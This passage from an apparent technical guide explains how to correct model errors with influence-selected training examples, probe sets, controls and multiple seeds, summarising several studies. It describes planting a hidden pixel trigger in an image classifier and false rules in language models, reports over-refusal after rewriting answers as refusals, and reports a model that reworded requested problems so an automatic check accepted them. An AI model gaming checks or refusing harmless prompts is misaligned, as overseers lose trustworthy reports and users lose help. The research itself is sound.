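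Several similar corrections can together change the curvature a lot, even if each has a small weight. It is therefore safer to add corrections in small batches and rescore the remaining candidates after each batch. If retraining between batches takes too much compute, penalizing overlap with the corrections already chosen is a reasonable substitute.

After a correction that moves many predictions, at least the gradients of the examples near it need recomputing, since their errors have changed most. Comparing the gradient similarities of a few dozen pairs of inputs before and after training can show whether the features have changed too. If the similarities have shifted noticeably, the curvature and all the gradients need recomputing. They also need recomputing after a new stage of training, such as fine-tuning on a different kind of data, and whenever the model has learned a distinction it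 could not make when the old scores were computed.

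## Choosing corrective examples and testing how far the correction spreads

Influence scores help to choose corrective examples, but to find out how far a correction spread, one has to test the model on inputs outside the training set. The same procedure works for one relabelled photograph or for thousands of rewritten answers:

1. State the error as a rule, including where the rule happens to give the right answer.
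2. Build sets of probe inputs at increasing distances from the error and keep them out of training.
3. Choose the corrective examples.
4. Train one copy of the model on the corrections and another, the control, on equally many examples that are irrelevant to the error.
5. Repeat both with several random seeds.
6. Compare the two copies on each probe set separately.
7. Recompute the influence scores before choosing more corrections.

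### Stating the error and building the probe sets

A description of the error should predict the model's output on new inputs. "The classifier outputs 'chair' whenever a photograph shows upholstery" is more useful than "the classifier mistakes cats for chairs" because it predicts which cat photographs will be mislabeled. It also covers photographs, such as those of armchairs, for which the faulty rule gives the right answer. A correction can easily make the classifier get these photographs wrong, and a test that covers only the known errors would not detect the change.

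| Probe set | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Near copies | The same cat on the same sofa, cropped | Did the model learn the correction? |
| Same rule, different appearance or wording | A dog on a padded bench | Did the correction reach the rest of the error? |
| Just across the boundary | An empty armchair with a furry cushion | Did it spoil answers that were right? |
| Unrelated | Lorries and frogs | Did it cause damage elsewhere? |

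For a language model, the second set should include facts stated in reverse order, other answer formats and other languages, since each of these can limit how far the correction spreads.

The set of unrelated probes needs to be the largest, because damage there is usually rare. If a correction breaks 1% of unrelated answers, a set of 100 probes has a 37% chance of missing all of them. With 300 probes, the chance is 5%.

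### A planted error and a matched control

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, carried out most of these steps for an error they had planted in an image classifier. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a faint marker, four pixels square, in the corner of every automobile photograph. All the labels were correct, but the network learned to rely on the marker. When they added the marker to 9,000 test photographs of other things, the prediction changed for 33.5% of them, compared with 1.2% before the network had seen any markers.

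Half of the corrective examples were photographs of other classes with the marker added and the true label kept, and the other half were automobiles without the marker. The matched control used the same photographs and labels but no markers, so it lacked only the evidence against the false rule. A second control used random photographs. Every update also replayed 5,000 other images in each of five epochs.

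| Examples added | Fall in reliance: counterexamples | Same photographs, no markers | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

After training on fifty counterexamples, the network's reliance on the marker fell by 0.234, from 0.335 to about 0.10. It also fell by 0.087 in a control where no photograph had a marker. That smaller fall did not grow with the number of examples, so it probably came from the further training and the replayed images. The influence of the counterexamples is therefore the difference between the corrected model and the control, which averaged 0.146. Calculating this difference for each probe set and plotting it against distance gives an influence curve for the whole correction.

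The counterexamples beat the matched control in all five seeds. If neither update were better, this would happen by chance one time in 32 (2⁵). With only four seeds, the chance of them all agreeing in this way would be one in 16, so this kind of test needs at least five seeds to reach significance at the 5% level.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the updates to a network that had never learned the false rule, and its overall accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point. However, they measured reliance using the same marker, in the same corner, as in the corrections, so the result doesn't show whether the network would also ignore a larger marker or one in another corner. The second probe set would test this.

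### Where the corrections have to be

A correction also has to be close enough to the error to affect it. In their other experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a system that searches a five-dimensional space for the best point, fitting a model to its results so far and using that model to choose where to look next. After 332 observations, the system typically ranked a broad, easily found region above a narrow, remote one that was slightly better on average (0.73 against 0.67). They kept the 19 of 20 runs that had made this mistake and had not found another better region, then added a few true observations to each and refitted the model.

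| Observations added | Runs corrected: random locations | Near the neglected region | At its exact centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 19 | 13 | 19 |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 16 | 19 |
| 5 | 0 of 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 10 | 0 of 19 | 19 | 19 |

The random observations probably failed because too few landed near the neglected region. If that region covered a fifth of the range in each of the five dimensions, it would fill 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of the space, and the chance that at least one of ten random points landed in it would be about 0.3%.

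In one run, the ranking became correct with one added observation, wrong again with two and correct with five, so a correct ranking can be lost when more observations are added. The corrections were also local. Predictions in the neglected region improved in every run, but the error over the whole space did not fall correspondingly. As a check, Zhang and colleagues built a second set of worlds with the same 332 observations, but where the system's original ranking was right. None of the added observations reversed that ranking.

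In both experiments, the researchers knew the error in advance and could look up the truth. The results show that well-placed evidence can correct a known error, but they give little guidance on how to find an unknown one.

### From relabelling to rewriting

The simplest correction is to change the label of a harmful example. In *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, Kong, Shen and Huang (2022) used influence functions to find training examples that raise the loss on a small, trusted validation set, then relabelled them and retrained the model.

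Their analysis shows how much more relabelling does than removal. Take a model with two classes and let *p* be the probability that it gives to an example's current label. Write *s* for the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The total gradient of the loss then changes by

$$\text{remove: } (1-p)\,\nabla s, \qquad \text{flip: } (1-p)\,\nabla s + p\,\nabla s = \nabla s$$

The estimated effect of flipping the label is therefore 1/(1 − *p*) times that of removing the example. It is twice as large when *p* is 0.5 and a hundred times as large when *p* is 0.99. The real gap is smaller for memorised examples, because influence functions underestimate the effect of removing them.

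For logistic regression on two classes of handwritten digits, relabelling cut the test loss from 1.60 to 0.04 when 80% of the images were mislabelled. When every label was already correct, relabelling the 530 images scored as even slightly harmful raised the loss from 0.025 to 0.090. The method was less reliable for neural networks. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the loss of one convolutional network from 0.77 to 0.61 but raised that of a simpler one from 1.16 to 1.26. With more than two classes, the new label only pushes the model away from the old class and doesn't identify the right one.

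Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, searched for the smallest set of training labels to change in order to reverse a single prediction. This set was often less than 2% of the training labels. Because the search targets only one prediction, changing those labels may not necessarily correct the rule behind the error.

For language models, the closest equivalent is rewriting answers. Luo and colleagues found that this worked, while deletion and upweighting did not. They rewrote 2.5% of each model's fine-tuning answers as abstentions, and the table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model then declined.

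| Model | Unmodified | Random examples rewritten | Most positive influence | Most negative influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking worked, so the size of an influence score seems to matter more than its sign when choosing what to rewrite. The effect generally grew as the share of rewritten data rose from 1.25% to 2.5% and then 5%. Rankings from the smallest model were also useful for choosing examples for the other three models, which could save a lot of computation.

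Luo and colleagues also tried rewriting the examples that the model represented most strongly as unanswerable. This added little, probably because many of those examples already had an abstaining answer, and a corrective example helps most where the existing answer is wrong.

The gains were largest for the two kinds of question that Luo and colleagues had used to compute influence, those with no known answer and those with a false premise. On questions that lacked necessary context, influence-selected rewrites did not consistently beat random ones. Some of the change also spread to answerable questions. When OLMo2-7B declined a question, it was right to do so 77% of the time before rewriting, 68% to 71% after influence-selected rewriting, and 73% after random rewriting.

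A control was just as useful for judging side effects. Rewriting influential examples as abstentions lowered OLMo2-1B's score on grade-school mathematics from 38.7% to 36.2%, but rewriting random examples lowered it to 35.5%, so the drop doesn't seem to be specific to rewriting influential examples.

In Luo and colleagues' safety experiment, the score on harmless prompts (XSTest) halved to 0.252 when training examples were rewritten as refusals, and it fell to the same value when they were rewritten as compliance. Over-refusal, the explanation Luo and colleagues give, is plausible but can't be the only cause. The rewritten answers were stock sentences, such as a promise to comply with no actual help, and this may have hurt the model's answers in both cases.

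### Choosing examples on both sides of the boundary

If corrective examples all change the model's answer in the same direction, they leave it unclear where the new rule stops applying, so it is sensible to include cases where the old answer was right. Zhang and colleagues did this by mixing unmarked photographs of automobiles with marked photographs of other things. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) describes a method that uses self-influence to find a small group of examples already in the training set that contradict a false association, then fine-tunes the biased model on them.

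Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a new rule can stay mostly confined to the intended problems when the training data also include problems where it doesn't apply. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to multiply its final answer by 1.25 on mathematics problems that mentioned percentages, ratios or fractions. The training data contained 1,164 of these problems and 1,746 others with correct answers. Accuracy on test problems of the first kind fell from 67% to about 6%, while accuracy on other problems fell from 77% to about 70%. The researchers did not run a version without the correctly answered problems, so it isn't clear how much those problems limited the spread.

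Another way to limit the spread is to train on inputs very close to the model's decision boundary. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) fine-tunes a classifier to make it less confident about particular training photographs. The method trains on slightly altered versions of those photographs, using the nearest ones that the classifier already labels differently from the originals. This changes the boundary locally and preserves accuracy on test images. However, the method suits forgetting better than correction, because the altered photographs don't teach the classifier the right answer.

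### A correction that came with a new wrong rule

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model to misread "at most *n*" as "less than *n*" in counting problems. They then trained it by self-play, in which the model writes problems and learns from its own solutions that match an answer key. When the key came from the model's own code, the key contained the same misreading and the model did not recover. When the key came from a copy of the model without the misreading, accuracy on problems that expose the error rose from 0.05 or less to between 0.23 and 0.58 after three rounds.

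They also tested lists that don't contain the limit, for which the old misreading gives the right count. On these problems, the share of answers that were too high rose from 0.07 or less to between 0.18 and 0.38. The model increasingly counted the nearest value above the limit. For a list of 4, 9 and 13, the rules give the following counts.

| Limit | Correct rule | Old misreading | New wrong rule |
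|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (in the list) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 (not in the list) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Almost every correction looked like the first row, where the correct rule and the new wrong rule agree. Of 10,924 "at most" problems that the model wrote, only four left the limit out of the list. In the longest run, accuracy on problems that expose the old error reached 0.88 after six rounds, while correct answers on the neighbouring problems fell from 37 to 23 out of 50.

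One-sided corrections are only one possible cause, and the study can't separate them from two others. Self-play selected solutions by their final count, and 11% of the solutions that Chauhan and colleagues could check listed a value above the limit but still reached the right total. The planted examples had always included the limit in the list, so the model may have learned to expect it there.

Training on neighbouring cases too is the obvious way to prevent the new error, but whether it works is still unknown because the experiment meant to test it failed. When Chauhan and colleagues asked the model for problems with the limit missing from the list, it wrote none in 2,061 checkable attempts. It often changed the wording of the problem instead, for example by adding that the limit itself doesn't count, which made the misreading correct. Their automatic check accepted these problems because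 both answer keys agreed on them. The copy without the misreading wrote the requested cases in 27% of its checkable problems. A fair test would need cases written by a script or checked directly.

The study also shows why these experiments need controls and more than one seed. The model originally predicted that Python rounds 54.5 to 55, when Python rounds halves to the nearest even number. Training on executed code cut this error from about 61% of answers to 4%. But the error rate also fell in a control that never trained on a problem exposing the error, to 37% in one seed and 56% in the other. In one seed, the corrected model started rounding some other halves wrongly, such as 55.5 to 55, so its accuracy over all halves was no better than the control's. An untargeted error in converting text to whole numbers became more common in all the models trained on Python problems.

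Choosing corrections from a model's own answers also works poorly when almost all of them contain the error, so correct answers need to come from another source. Chauhan and colleagues trained only on problems that the model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. A second planted misreading, counting list positions from zero, affected almost every answer, so few corrective solutions entered training. After six rounds in one run, the misreading's rate had fallen only from 100% to 96%.

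### Earlier answers that a correction breaks

A correction can also cause errors on questions that seem unrelated to it. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, corrected errors in three language models and rechecked 3,600 examples from 36 earlier tasks. In one case, correcting a multiple-choice question about public relations made the model wrongly label two questions about losing weight quickly as non-duplicates. The table shows the logits of the two competing tokens.

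| Token | Change at the corrected question | Weight-loss question: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Duplicates" | −3.78 | −2.23 | −2.63 |
| "Not" | −3.38 | −2.30 | −2.56 |

Neither token had a real chance of being the answer to the corrected question, so the large changes there had no visible effect. About a tenth of each change carried over to the weight-loss question, where "duplicates" had been ahead of "not" by only 0.07. The carried-over changes were enough to put "not" ahead by 0.07.

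For small steps, the neural tangent kernel *K* gives the share of a change that carries over from the corrected input *x* to another input *x*′:

$$\Delta z(x') \approx K(x', x)\, K(x, x)^{-1}\, \Delta z(x)$$

where *z* is the list of logits. Computing *K* for a whole language model takes too many gradients, so Jin and Ren trained small models to predict which examples would break. One estimates how much of the logit change carries over, and another learns a similarity score directly from past cases. They compared both with a simple baseline that predicts an example will break if it has often broken before. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that are right with the share of broken examples found, on a scale from 0 to 100.

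| Prediction based on | BART0, 400 million parameters | FLAN-T5, 780 million | FLAN-T5, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the example broke before | 55.8 | 48.4 | 41.4 |
| Carried-over logit changes | 57.2 | 40.9 | 31.4 |
| Learned similarity | 67.2 | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The learned similarity was best, but on FLAN-T5 it barely beat the baseline. Some answers seem to change easily whatever the correction is, presumably because two options are nearly tied, as in the weight-loss example. A list of answers with narrow margins would therefore be an easy addition to the unrelated probe set.

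Even these modest predictions made replay much more effective. When Jin and Ren corrected a sequence of errors in BART0, its accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by 9.3%. The drop was 5.8% when they replayed random earlier examples, and 1.6% when they replayed the same number of examples that the learned similarity predicted the model would start getting wrong. On FLAN-T5, accuracy fell by 3.3 to 5.5% without replay and by 0.1 to 0.6% with the predicted examples.

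Later corrections also undid some earlier ones. More than 95% of corrections worked immediately after training, but only 67 to 85% of those on FLAN-T5 still worked at the end of the sequence. Earlier corrections therefore belong in the probe sets for later ones.

Facts can be even easier to forget. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on facts about new people sharply reduced a model's recall of older facts within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. Adding more new people made the forgetting worse, and replaying old facts prevented only part of it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in both base models and instruction-tuned ones. It also proposes replaying text generated by the model itself, which could help people who don't have the pretraining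 data.

An error that has disappeared from the model's answers may still be easy to bring back. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), small models learned sequences from an artificial grammar and then trained on sequences without some of its rules. They soon stopped following the missing rules, but the internal representations behind those rules deteriorated only after much longer training. Repeating the probes after any later fine-tuning is therefore worthwhile.

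### Signs of a failed correction

The three main failures leave different patterns in the probe sets.

| Failure | Sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorises the correction without it spreading | Near copies improve, but reworded cases improve no more than in the control | More varied wording, formats and settings |
| The correction spreads too far | The corrected answer appears across the boundary, where the old answer was right | Boundary cases with their correct answers, and fewer or less uniform corrections |
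| The error moves elsewhere | The old error fades, but a different kind of wrong answer appears nearby | Corrections on both sides, and a new statement of the error |

It helps to record which wrong answer the model gives, because you often can't tell from accuracy alone whether an error remains or has moved. Chauhan and colleagues found the new counting rule because they recorded whether wrong counts were too high. The direction matters too, because a correction on one side can make the error worse on the other, as it did in the three-point regression.

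When a correction spreads too far because its content is surprising, rewording it is a sensible first response, as the remedies for priming suggest. Deleting the examples that seem responsible is less promising because filtering often fails. If the control model improves as much on near copies as the corrected model does, the corrections probably had no effect, and choosing different ones makes more sense than adding more.

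Influence scores from the models before and after a correction are not directly comparable. Luo and colleagues therefore measured the effect of rewriting answers by keeping the original model fixed and scoring each example with its old answer and then with its new one. Examples that had discouraged abstention encouraged it with their new answers. The researchers repeated the comparison with Bayesian influence functions at checkpoints throughout training, using the same parameter samples for both answers, and the rewritten answers consistently scored higher. Choosing the next corrections, however, requires scores from the corrected model, and it is safer to use the ranking of these scores than to compare their sizes with the old ones.
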